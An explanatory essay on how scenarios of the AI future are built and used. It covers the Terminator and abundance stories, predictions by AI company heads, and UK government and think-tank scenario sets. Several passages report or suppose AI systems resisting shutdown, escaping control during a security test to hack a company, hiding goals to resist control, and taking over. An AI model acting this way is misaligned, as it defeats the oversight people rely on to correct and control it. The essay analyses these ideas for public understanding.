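# Scenarios of the AI future: the "Terminator" and abundance stories, how they are built, and how they are used in public debate

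## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenarios of the AI future describe how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop over the coming years or decades, and what would then happen to people. Film-makers, company heads, economists and AI researchers all produce them. Two have long dominated public discussion: the "Terminator" story, in which machines turn violently on humanity, and the abundance story, in which machines produce plenty for everyone and people hardly need to work. Specialists have added a growing number of more detailed scenarios, some with dated events.

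Nearly all AI scenarios use a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, which can happen without malice. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, making progress far faster than human researchers could achieve alone.

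### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a description of events that could follow from stated assumptions, with no claim that they will happen. A forecast is a claim about how likely a defined event is, or when it will happen.

A scenario might assume that by 2030 an AI system can do a clerk's work for less than the clerk's wage, and that the law in some mid-sized country lets firms use it freely. Firms there stop hiring school-leavers for office jobs, and a few years later they let experienced staff go too. Income-tax receipts fall, and the government, short of money, comes to depend on the handful of companies that run the systems. A forecast on the same subject might be: "There is a 30% chance that office employment in this country will be at least a third lower at the end of 2035 than at the end of 2026."

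In 2036 a statistician can check whether the forecast event happened. One result is weak evidence of the forecast's quality, since a 30% chance is compatible with either outcome, but over many such forecasts, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. The scenario can't be tested this way. Its writer never claimed that office employment would fall, so a rise would not prove the writer wrong. Critics can still ask whether each step follows from the assumptions, and whether the assumptions are worth considering.

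Usage in the field is looser than this. Stephen Millett, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, points out that every forecast depends on assumptions too. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), he therefore accepts calling scenarios forecasts, as long as "forecast" covers any considered expectation about the future. The narrower usage is worth keeping for AI, because readers easily take a story about AI with specific dates for a prediction, whatever its author intended.

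### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Scenario planning began with Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and in Millett's account he convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He gave these sequences no probabilities because he meant them as hypothetical.

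Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* defines scenarios as attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. One benefit of writing out what happens next is that analysts have to work through details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and so find the points where somebody's choice could change the course of events. The text also answers two complaints that people now make about AI scenarios. The first is that only a paranoid mind would invent such plots, and the reply is that planners have a duty to think about what can go wrong. The second is that scenarios lose touch with reality, and the reply is that nobody knows the future well enough to be sure, and that a bad scenario discredits itself but not the method. The second reply is not entirely convincing, because readers who can't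 tell which scenarios have lost touch with reality also can't tell which are worth reading.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method into business. He objected that forecasts are usually right because they assume tomorrow will resemble today, but fail when a large change makes them most necessary. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives an example from the summer of 1981, when the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

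Shell's first attempts at scenarios failed because the planners listed uncertainties without explaining them. At the French subsidiary, Wack's group built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it alone. The scenarios led to obvious and conflicting strategies that helped nobody decide anything. A set of four scenarios for the whole company, in 1971, was just as unhelpful to top management.

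So the planners asked what the decision-makers in each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to keep money losing value in a bank. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink in the second half of the decade, which gave it a reason to raise prices and perhaps to pump less. Wack reports that no country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the proceeds. Meanwhile, demand was climbing fast. Together, these facts made a supply disruption look almost certain, though its timing and size were still unknown.

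In September 1972 they presented top management with scenarios in which the disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but the actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

Shell (2013), in a booklet on 40 years of its scenarios, states that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst". Wack was more cautious, writing that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentation in the months after it, and that the events of October 1973 convinced the remaining doubters. Both accounts come from inside the company, and one firm's success over a decade is weak evidence for the method. They also describe a success in understanding more than in prediction, since the date was wrong. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future.

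Wack's generation also changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn had used the word for a path from the present to some later point, while Wack, and Ian Wilson at General Electric, used it for alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led to them. AI scenarios come in both forms. A path gives readers much more to check than a description of the world in 2050 that doesn't explain how it came about.

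### How an improbable scenario can be useful

Shell's planners did not believe the most effective scenario in their 1972 set. Many managers assumed that enough oil would always be found, so the planners described a future in which it was and listed the conditions this required. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each province, which makes it less than 3% for three independent provinces. Producing countries would have to deplete their oil happily for the benefit of consumers. And because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand. The planners called this the "three-miracles" scenario. According to Wack, its improbability made the managers see how disruptive the coming change would be, because business as usual could continue only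 if all three miracles happened.

The same exercise works on the office example. Someone who expects AI to take over clerical work without affecting wages can list everything that would have to happen for that to come true, and then count how many items on the list are very unlikely.

To see why improbability is no fatal defect, it helps to keep apart some words that ordinary speech runs together. Voros (2015), in *On examining Preposterous! futures*, gives short definitions, which apply to the office example as follows:

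| Kind of future | Meaning | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet | AI runs every office through a technique still undiscovered |
| Plausible | could happen, as far as people now understand the world | the government comes to depend on a few AI companies |
| Probable | likely to happen, usually judging by current trends | whatever a careful forecaster would put the highest odds on |
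| Desirable (Voros's "preferable") | ought to happen, in somebody's judgement | clerks work half the hours for the same pay |

Desirability is a value judgement, separate from the other three categories, so a desirable future can be improbable and a probable one dreadful. The clerk and the shareholder may disagree about which futures are desirable. The boundaries between categories also shift over time. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* repeats Voros's example of the Moon landing, which at first seemed preposterous and then became, step by step, possible, plausible and finally expected.

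"Plausible" is the least clear of these terms. Lang and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, reserve it for scenarios with enough evidence behind them to count as "occurrable", while Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. When a commentator calls an AI scenario implausible, it is fair to ask whether they mean that the events could not happen, probably won't happen, or just sound strange. Hudson Institute warns against judging scenarios by how strange they sound, since many real events seem plausible only because they happened.

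Kahn, Wack and most of their successors opposed giving scenarios probabilities. Numbers suggest a precision that nobody has, and once one scenario is labelled "most likely", people stop preparing for the others. Teams can also usually agree that a story is plausible, but rarely on its odds. Millett, however, observes that managers told to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the one that suits the company's culture and hopes, and that having to state a probability forces them to explain themselves. He has a stake in the matter, because he worked for years on software that assigns such probabilities. It takes up to 24 factors, gives each outcome a starting probability, and adjusts the figures according to expert judgements of how the outcomes affect one another. Still, his point is hard to answer, because an instruction to treat four scenarios as equally likely is itself a probability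 judgement, and usually an odd one. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think that choosing between plausibility and probability has held the field back and propose combining them.

### Three types of scenario

It is more useful to sort scenarios by what their users need to know than by subject or length. The most familiar classification, in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006), uses three such needs to define three types of scenario, and divides each type in two.

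**Predictive** scenarios answer the question "What will happen?" They include plain forecasts and what-if studies, such as an estimate of office employment if the price of AI halves. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn would have refused to call these scenarios, but include them because many practitioners do. Under the definitions above, a predictive scenario that comes with a likelihood is a forecast.

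**Explorative** scenarios answer the question "What can happen?" Some explore the effects of forces outside the user's control, and others explore the effects of the user's own choices. A trade union might explore how cheap AI would affect its members, and separately what would happen if the union went on strike, bargained or retrained its members. Shell's 1972 scenarios and the invented story about the clerks are both explorative.

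**Normative** scenarios describe how a specific target could be reached. The writer first chooses an outcome, such as a country where office staff work half the hours for the same pay, and then looks for steps that lead to it, either within existing institutions or by changing them. Working backwards from a desired future is called backcasting. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* adds that the chosen outcome may also be one to avoid, and that the exercise can be worthwhile even for a far-fetched goal such as world government.

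Much disagreement about AI futures comes from mistaking one type of scenario for another. Critics who attack a normative scenario for being unlikely miss its purpose, though they can fairly ask whether the steps it proposes would work.

### Narrative, framing and imaginary

Most people encounter a scenario as a narrative, meaning an account that ties events together through characters, causes and an ending, rather than as a list of assumptions. In the office example, the narrative might follow one insurance clerk from her first week with the new system to the day her department closes. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), all scenario methods turn complex information into something like a short story. Still, a scenario can have hardly any narrative, as when it is presented as a table of end states. A film about killer robots is a narrative,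 but it may not be a scenario, because its writers may never have stated any assumptions.

Framing is a way of presenting a subject that makes some features prominent and leaves others out. "AI destroys a third of office jobs" and "AI frees a third of office staff from routine work" could describe the same events. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that a frame can promote a definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. He illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same outcome was worded "400 people will die". Entman stresses that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes,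 and neither sentence about office staff mentions who owns the AI.

A sociotechnical imaginary is broader than a scenario or a forecast. It is a shared vision, backed by institutions, of the future a technology should bring. Sheila Jasanoff, who coined the term with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009, defined imaginaries in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) traces how this definition extended the idea from nations to companies, professions and social movements. In the example, an imaginary exists once the government has made the automated office the country's road to prosperity, with a ministry, a budget and a school curriculum built around it. The abundance story can become an imaginary once institutions organise around it, but the "Terminator" story cannot, because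 nobody desires that future.

### Three questions for any AI scenario

Researchers increasingly write scenarios about AI. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies; 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. They also quote the foresight scholar Cynthia Selin, who warns that scenarios are "always selective and political". Because a writer has to leave nearly everything out, it helps to ask the same questions of every scenario.

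- **Who is in control?** Do people still direct the AI systems and retain the ability to stop them, or have they lost that ability, suddenly or by degrees?
- **What happens to work?** Which tasks do people still do, and what do they live on if they no longer earn wages?
- **Who holds power?** Who owns the systems, who sets the rules for them, and who has no say?

In the story of the clerks, people remain formally in charge, office work shrinks, and power moves to a few companies. If only the last of these changed, and the public owned the systems and shared the proceeds, the same technology and job losses could lead to something close to the abundance story.

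## What do the "Terminator" and abundance stories say, and where do they come from?

The "Terminator" story takes its name from James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, though most of its parts are older. People usually tell it as four claims:

1. A machine becomes aware of itself.
2. It comes to see people as a threat.
3. It has command of weapons.
4. It uses them to wage war on humanity.

The abundance story has four claims as well:

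1. AI and robots make thinking and physical work very cheap.
2. Goods and services become plentiful.
3. Nobody has to work for a living.
4. Everyone shares in the gains.

The first two claims in the second list are about technology and economics. The fourth is political, and the third depends on the fourth because people without wages need some other income.

### From *R.U.R.* to Skynet

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, traces stories about intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*. The modern machine rebellion begins with Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), where it grows out of an abundance story. The play introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, forced labour. Its robots are artificial people, made of something like flesh, whom the company Rossum's Universal Robots sells as cheap workers. The company's general manager predicts that within ten years they will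 produce so much that goods will have no price and poverty will end. Then people stop having children, and governments arm the robots as soldiers. A scientist at the company makes some of them more like humans, and the robots rebel, killing everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

In the 1940s the fear spread from artificial workers to computers. Oxford University Press (2018) collected press reactions to British mathematician Alan Turing's machines. Newspapers warned that humans might die out as victims of "their own brain products", or survive as button-pushers serving an aristocracy of super-minds. When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

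In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives the supercomputer Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles, reasoning that a machine will not panic. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until they restore it. The merged system then announces that it will rule the world, abolish war, famine and disease, and in time win people's love. Attempts to sabotage the system fail.

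In *The Terminator*, a soldier from 2029 explains that Skynet, a computer built for American defence, "got smart", judged all people to be a threat and started a nuclear war. Its machines hunted the survivors, who organised and were close to winning. To prevent their victory, Skynet sent a robot with human skin back to 1984 to kill the mother of their future leader. The film barely explains how Skynet came to think. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), added the idea that Skynet became self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires its missiles in response.

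Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) treat *The Terminator*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix* as versions of one warning, which they trace to Frankenstein, that technology will one day destroy us. Grouping the stories this way leaves out a lot. The artificial humans of *Blade Runner* mainly want to live longer than the four years their makers allow them, and the computer Colossus wants to rule people rather than kill them. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a military supercomputer loses interest in war and takes up philosophy.

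### Where the film departs from expert accounts of the risk

Researchers who worry about AI mostly worry about misalignment, which can happen without most of what the film depicts. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) describe the core issue as control. They think the danger of a complete AI takeover is low. Two of the three work at Holistic AI, a company whose business is managing AI risk. Their example of misalignment is an automated hiring system that discriminates against some groups of applicants without anyone intending it.

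Such a system has no hatred, and a far more capable one could harm people without any. It would have a reason to get around people who stood between it and its goal, even if it didn't hate them, just as a builder can drain a pond without disliking frogs. The films are more careful about this than many retellings, since Skynet acts on a judgement about threats rather than out of hatred. The shutdown scene in *Terminator 2* comes closest to what researchers fear, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once somebody has switched the system off.

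The risk doesn't require consciousness either, because it depends on how well a system can plan and act. A chess program, for example, beats its opponent without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of the game.

The danger also does not require humanoid robots. Hilliard and colleagues complain that many people treat AI and robots as the same thing, although most AI software has no body and many robots have no AI. A system with internet access could send messages, move money, break into computers or persuade people to act for it. In July 2026, MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its most advanced models hacked a start-up after the company lost control of them during a security test.

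The film includes a human resistance because its plot needs a contest, so Skynet has to be strong enough to destroy civilisation but weak enough to lose to guerrillas. An AI much more capable than its opponents would have little reason to start a war it might lose, or to reveal itself before it had won. In some expert accounts there is no battle, because people hand over control step by step. The third of the film's four claims is the most plausible, because putting weapons under the command of software takes only a government's decision, whatever the software is like.

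### Abundance from Keynes to *Star Trek*

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote the classic version of the abundance story during the Great Depression. His *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicts that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" will be four to eight times as high. The prediction is based on compound growth. By his reckoning, capital that grows by 2% a year increases about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. A four- to eightfold rise in living standards over a century requires average growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

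Keynes's forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He also expected "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. In the long run, he expected people to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, mostly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do. He viewed the prospect of so much leisure with some dread because he thought most of the rich of his day, who already had it, had failed to do anything worthwhile with it.

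A Project Syndicate column finds that developed countries did become about as rich as Keynes expected, but that people in work still average 40 hours a week. He had assumed no major wars or large population growth, but incomes still rose that much despite a world war within ten years and a population that has since roughly quadrupled. Keynes himself supplied one possible reason why the leisure he expected did not follow. He separated absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we satisfy only by having more than they do. More output can satisfy absolute needs, but there may be no limit to relative ones. It is unclear how much of the 40-hour week this explains, since bargaining power, housing costs and a taste for better goods could also play a part.

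*Star Trek*, on television from 1966, gave the story its best-known images and moved the date to the 23rd and 24th centuries. Captains Kirk and Picard both explain to people from earlier times that their society has no money. Machines called replicators make meals and objects on demand, and people work to better themselves. Computers mostly remain tools. The writers never quite explain who gets the things that replicators cannot make, such as the vineyard in France that Picard's family still has. Today's versions of the story are still compared to *Star Trek*. The Singju Post (2026), for example, introduces an interview with Elon Musk by describing a "Star Trek-style future of radical abundance".

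### The company heads

Three heads of AI companies have since predicted much earlier dates. Each has money at stake in being believed, which is a reason to weigh the steps of his argument more than his confidence.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could happen "if everything goes right". This makes it a scenario in the sense used here, although he also calls its contents predictions. He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he considers what would follow in the five to ten years after its arrival.

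Amodei's answer depends on what would still slow progress once intelligence is plentiful. Cells take days to grow, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets hard limits. He nevertheless thinks a shortage of talent is the main constraint on big discoveries in biology. He points out that the natural system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more gifted researchers. His main prediction, which e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes, is that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years. The tenfold speedup is his own estimate, based on experience and a handful of examples, and nearly everything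 else he promises for medicine depends on it.

Amodei also covers poverty, government and work, but he is most specific about health. He has also written a darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that powerful AI was possibly one to two years away and warned that it might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

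In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that 2025 has brought AI agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 will likely bring systems with novel insights, and that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the physical world. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s through feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, profits pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots and the factories and data centres that AI needs. He expects the cost of intelligence to then fall towards the cost of electricity.

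Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He sets two conditions for a good outcome. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Then superintelligence must become cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country holding too much of it. He says far less about how to meet these conditions than about the benefits that would follow.

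Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes furthest. Fortune (2024) quotes him describing a "benign scenario" in which probably none of us has a job and everyone receives a "universal high income". Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he also said money would be irrelevant in that time. By July he was saying that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years and that robots will help make money meaningless within ten, according to The Economist's article on its interview with him, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (2026).

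Musk argues that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, so money loses its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone could consume. This leaves out Keynes's relative needs and things that robots can't multiply, such as land in central London. Musk also told The Economist that governments should simply send people cheques, and that he would be fine with paying trillions in tax. Both proposals assume that money still works, so they make more sense as a plan for the years before 2036 than as a description of life afterwards.

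The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the premise but disputed the fourth claim. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He favours a universal basic income and warns that without active policy, a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Musk does not address who would own the machines in his argument.

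The three forecasts end within six years of one another. Keynes's hundred years end in 2030, Amodei's five to ten years, counted from his earliest arrival date, end between 2031 and 2036, and Musk's decade ends in 2036. But they imply very different rates of growth. Achieving Keynes's eightfold rise in Musk's ten years would take growth of about 23% a year, and Musk promises much more than an eightfold rise.

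In the interview transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk says humans are unlikely to still be in charge in ten years, and compares our position to that of chimpanzees living with people. When the interviewer reminds him of his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, he answers only that the risk is "not zero" and that he has decided to look on the bright side. His abundance story thus shares the "Terminator" story's premise that people no longer control the machines, but it ends well for humanity.

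### Four hopes and four fears

The two stories are poorly matched, though they are often presented as the good and bad versions of the same future. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear | Where it appears in the two stories |
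|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Amodei shares the hope; the fear hardly appears |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The hope is the centre of the abundance story; Keynes also felt some of the fear |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Musk promises anything anyone can think of; the fear is missing |
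| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | The fear is the "Terminator" story; the hope is why the military builds Skynet |

The hope in the abundance story comes mainly from the second and third rows, and the fear in the "Terminator" story comes from the fourth. People who debate the two stories therefore compare ease with uprising, although the fear that corresponds to ease is obsolescence. Showing that killer robots are unlikely does not reassure a clerk who expects to become redundant.

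Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope with its fear. The same technology gives a clerk ease if she can choose to stop working and still has an income and a say, but makes her obsolete if her employer makes that choice for her. In the fourth row, a general who commands an army of machines has dominance only while they obey.

Both stories also leave out some possible futures. One is successful dominance, in which the machines obey perfectly and a small group uses them to rule everyone else. Another is alienation, which E. M. Forster described in *The Machine Stops* (1909). His characters live alone in underground rooms, where a vast machine provides everything they need, and they come to dislike meeting face to face. They have plenty and nobody rebels against them, but the story still ends in disaster when the machine breaks down. The typology makes these gaps easy to see, but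 it records what people have imagined and can't show how likely any of it is.

### Tegmark's wider menu

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) lists twelve scenarios for what could follow the arrival of superintelligence. Four of them show the range.

In the *libertarian utopia*, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and intelligent machines live side by side under a system of property rights. Machines make goods so cheaply that land becomes very valuable by comparison, and a human who owns a little can lease it to them and live comfortably for ever. People without property have no such income, and owners are secure only as long as far cleverer beings respect their titles and don't trick them into signing the land away.

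The *benevolent dictator* is an AI that governs the world well. It has abolished disease, poverty and crime, and divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, so a person can spend a week learning physics in one and a weekend partying in another. It bans weapons, rival AIs and any escape from its surveillance. Many people are still dissatisfied because humanity no longer decides anything important about its own future.

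A *gatekeeper* is an AI whose only task is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. It otherwise interferes as little as possible. Humans remain free, but they still have most of their problems and forgo much of the progress a less restricted AI could have brought.

*Conquerors* is the scenario on the list closest to *The Terminator*. The AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them, but by a method they don't see coming or even understand, so there is no war or resistance.

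Other writers arrange the possibilities along a single line. *Narratives of Possible AI Futures*, a talk abstract from the Norwegian Computing Center, places the narratives on a railway whose last station is human extinction, and each earlier stop represents an argument for a better outcome. The railway works well for a debate about extinction, but it has no obvious place for the benevolent dictator, under whom people are healthy, safe and rich but have no say in how the world is run.

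## How are expert scenarios about AI built and used?

Scenario planners can include futures like the benevolent dictator by drawing two crossed lines instead of one. Each line represents a driver, a factor that shapes how a scenario unfolds, such as the pace of AI progress or who owns the systems. Governments and think tanks have built sets of AI scenarios this way. Other writers tell one long story with dates, act out the future in games, work backwards from a future they want, or program a computer to list the possibilities.

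### Two drivers, four stories

The simplest version has six steps:

1. List the drivers that could affect the subject.
2. Rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
3. Cross the top two, which gives four combinations.
4. Write a story for each combination.
5. Check every story for contradictions.
6. Name early signs that would show which story events are following.

Suppose the government in the office example wants to plan for clerical work in 2035. Its team lists the pace of AI progress, the concentration of ownership, the ageing of the workforce and office rents. Ageing matters a lot, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it goes into all four stories as background. Rents are hard to predict but would have little effect on clerical work. Pace and ownership both matter a lot and are hard to predict, so the team crosses them to get the four stories.

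| | A few companies own the best systems | Many firms and public bodies own comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Employers close whole departments within three years, and most of the profits leave the country | Clerks lose their jobs just as fast, but some start firms of their own with the same tools, and so do fraudsters |
| Slow progress | Clerks keep their jobs, but their employers depend on one supplier and pay what it asks | Small firms adapt cheap tools to their needs, and most clerks have time to retrain |

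The story at the top right needs more work. If the best systems cost billions to train, the team has to explain how so many organisations came to own comparable ones. Perhaps a large company publishes its models for anyone to use. If nobody can think of a good reason, the team has to drop the story. For early signs, the team could track two measures. The gap in quality between the best free model and the best paid one would help tell the columns apart, and the number of school-leavers hired for office work would help tell the rows apart.

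The matrix is easy to understand, but it leaves out nearly everything that isn't on its axes. In this example, nothing prompts the team to ask whether the AI systems do what their owners intend, or whether there is a war. Four neat boxes can also make people think they understand a situation when they don't, as Wack's group found at Shell's French subsidiary.

In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) list further weaknesses of the workshops where experts usually build scenarios. Participants have time to consider only a few factors and typically produce three to five stories. They may favour familiar futures or stay close to the first assumption raised, and the evidence that scenario planning corrects such biases is mixed. Repeating the workshops whenever conditions change is also impractical, a serious drawback for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

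### More drivers: the British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, used five drivers for its first AI scenarios, which it prepared in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. They were the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and cooperation between countries. Taking only the two extremes of each driver gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores each of the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every driver:

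| Driver | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A matrix of pace and ownership would have merged two of these scenarios. In both "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", AI is highly capable and a few companies control it. But in the first, firms use narrow systems to automate jobs and face a public backlash. In the second, very general systems spread quickly through the economy and people's lives, and one may be too general for anyone to test for every use.

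The last row is low throughout, so none of the scenarios shows countries cooperating well. The office also left out any response by the British government, because officials need unsolved problems to test policies on, and it deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. These choices are sensible for a testing tool, but someone who takes the five scenarios as the full range of likely futures will be too pessimistic.

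The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the set in June 2026. It treats the loss of jobs as a sixth driver, separate from how widely people use AI, and groups five new scenarios by how far the technology gets by 2030:

- **AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.** In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt it and the disruption is small. In "Open Frontier", many adopt it, considerable numbers of people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain the harm.
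- **AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks.** In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", employers push people out of most tasks and the profits largely go overseas.
- **AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.** In "Take-Off", the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes a passage in which AI systems have "concealed goals to resist control and gain influence" that they picked up by accident in training.

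The pairs of scenarios are the most useful feature of the new set. The technology is about equally capable in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", so something other than its capability must explain why one leads to a boom with new jobs and the other to mass displacement.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took this approach further between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 drivers and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become, and public backlash because it works mostly through other drivers, such as the chance of a treaty. The team then turned each remaining driver into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For "Automated AI research", the answer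 is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team cut these down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that it could rule out, and its reasons, which the Centre for Future Generations sets out in unusual detail, were of very different kinds:

- **Contradiction.** One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the leading American company is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless an international agreement changes who develops AI.
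- **Implausibility.** The team assumed that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research.
- **Irrelevance.** The team dropped futures in which powerful models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think these unlikely, but it thought that misuse would teach policymakers more.

Only the first of these is a matter of logic. The second is a political judgement that could easily be wrong, and the third removes a hopeful future that the team considered possible. The procedure was therefore less neutral than "We started from all 512 combinations" makes it sound.

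The remaining combinations formed about ten groups, and after comments from 20 outside experts these became five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI hits technical limits | A slower, calmer period of useful, widely available tools | Criminals use freely available models for a wave of hacking |
| Big AI: a few companies dominate | Tireless digital workers drive growth, but labour may be left behind | A handful of firms become too powerful even for governments |
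| Diplomacy: a major incident slows development | Careful, controlled progress | A pause that competition undermines |
| Arms Race: the US and China compete | War | A long stand-off |
| Take-off: AI research accelerates sharply | People lose control | Many developers in many countries share the frontier |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes its five scenarios using two variables, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development. These allow only four combinations, so they can't distinguish all five scenarios. Diplomacy and Arms Race, for example, differ in how governments behave, which neither variable measures.

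The Plateau scenario, for example, has two endings. By early 2027 investors are losing patience, and the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but existing tools keep improving and getting cheaper, and by 2029 most people regard AI as ordinary. In the other ending the run succeeds. Four months later a rival called OmniAI releases a comparable model for anyone to download, with protections against misuse. A group of researchers breaks the protections in December 2027, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, delivery networks and town councils. More capable AI leads to the worse outcome here, which a reader would not guess from the scenario's position on the two axes.

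Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. CFG considered giving odds but decided they would distract policymakers from the decisions that lead to each outcome. Millett's objection applies to both sets, because officials who receive five scenarios without odds will assign their own.

### The dated storyline: *AI 2027*

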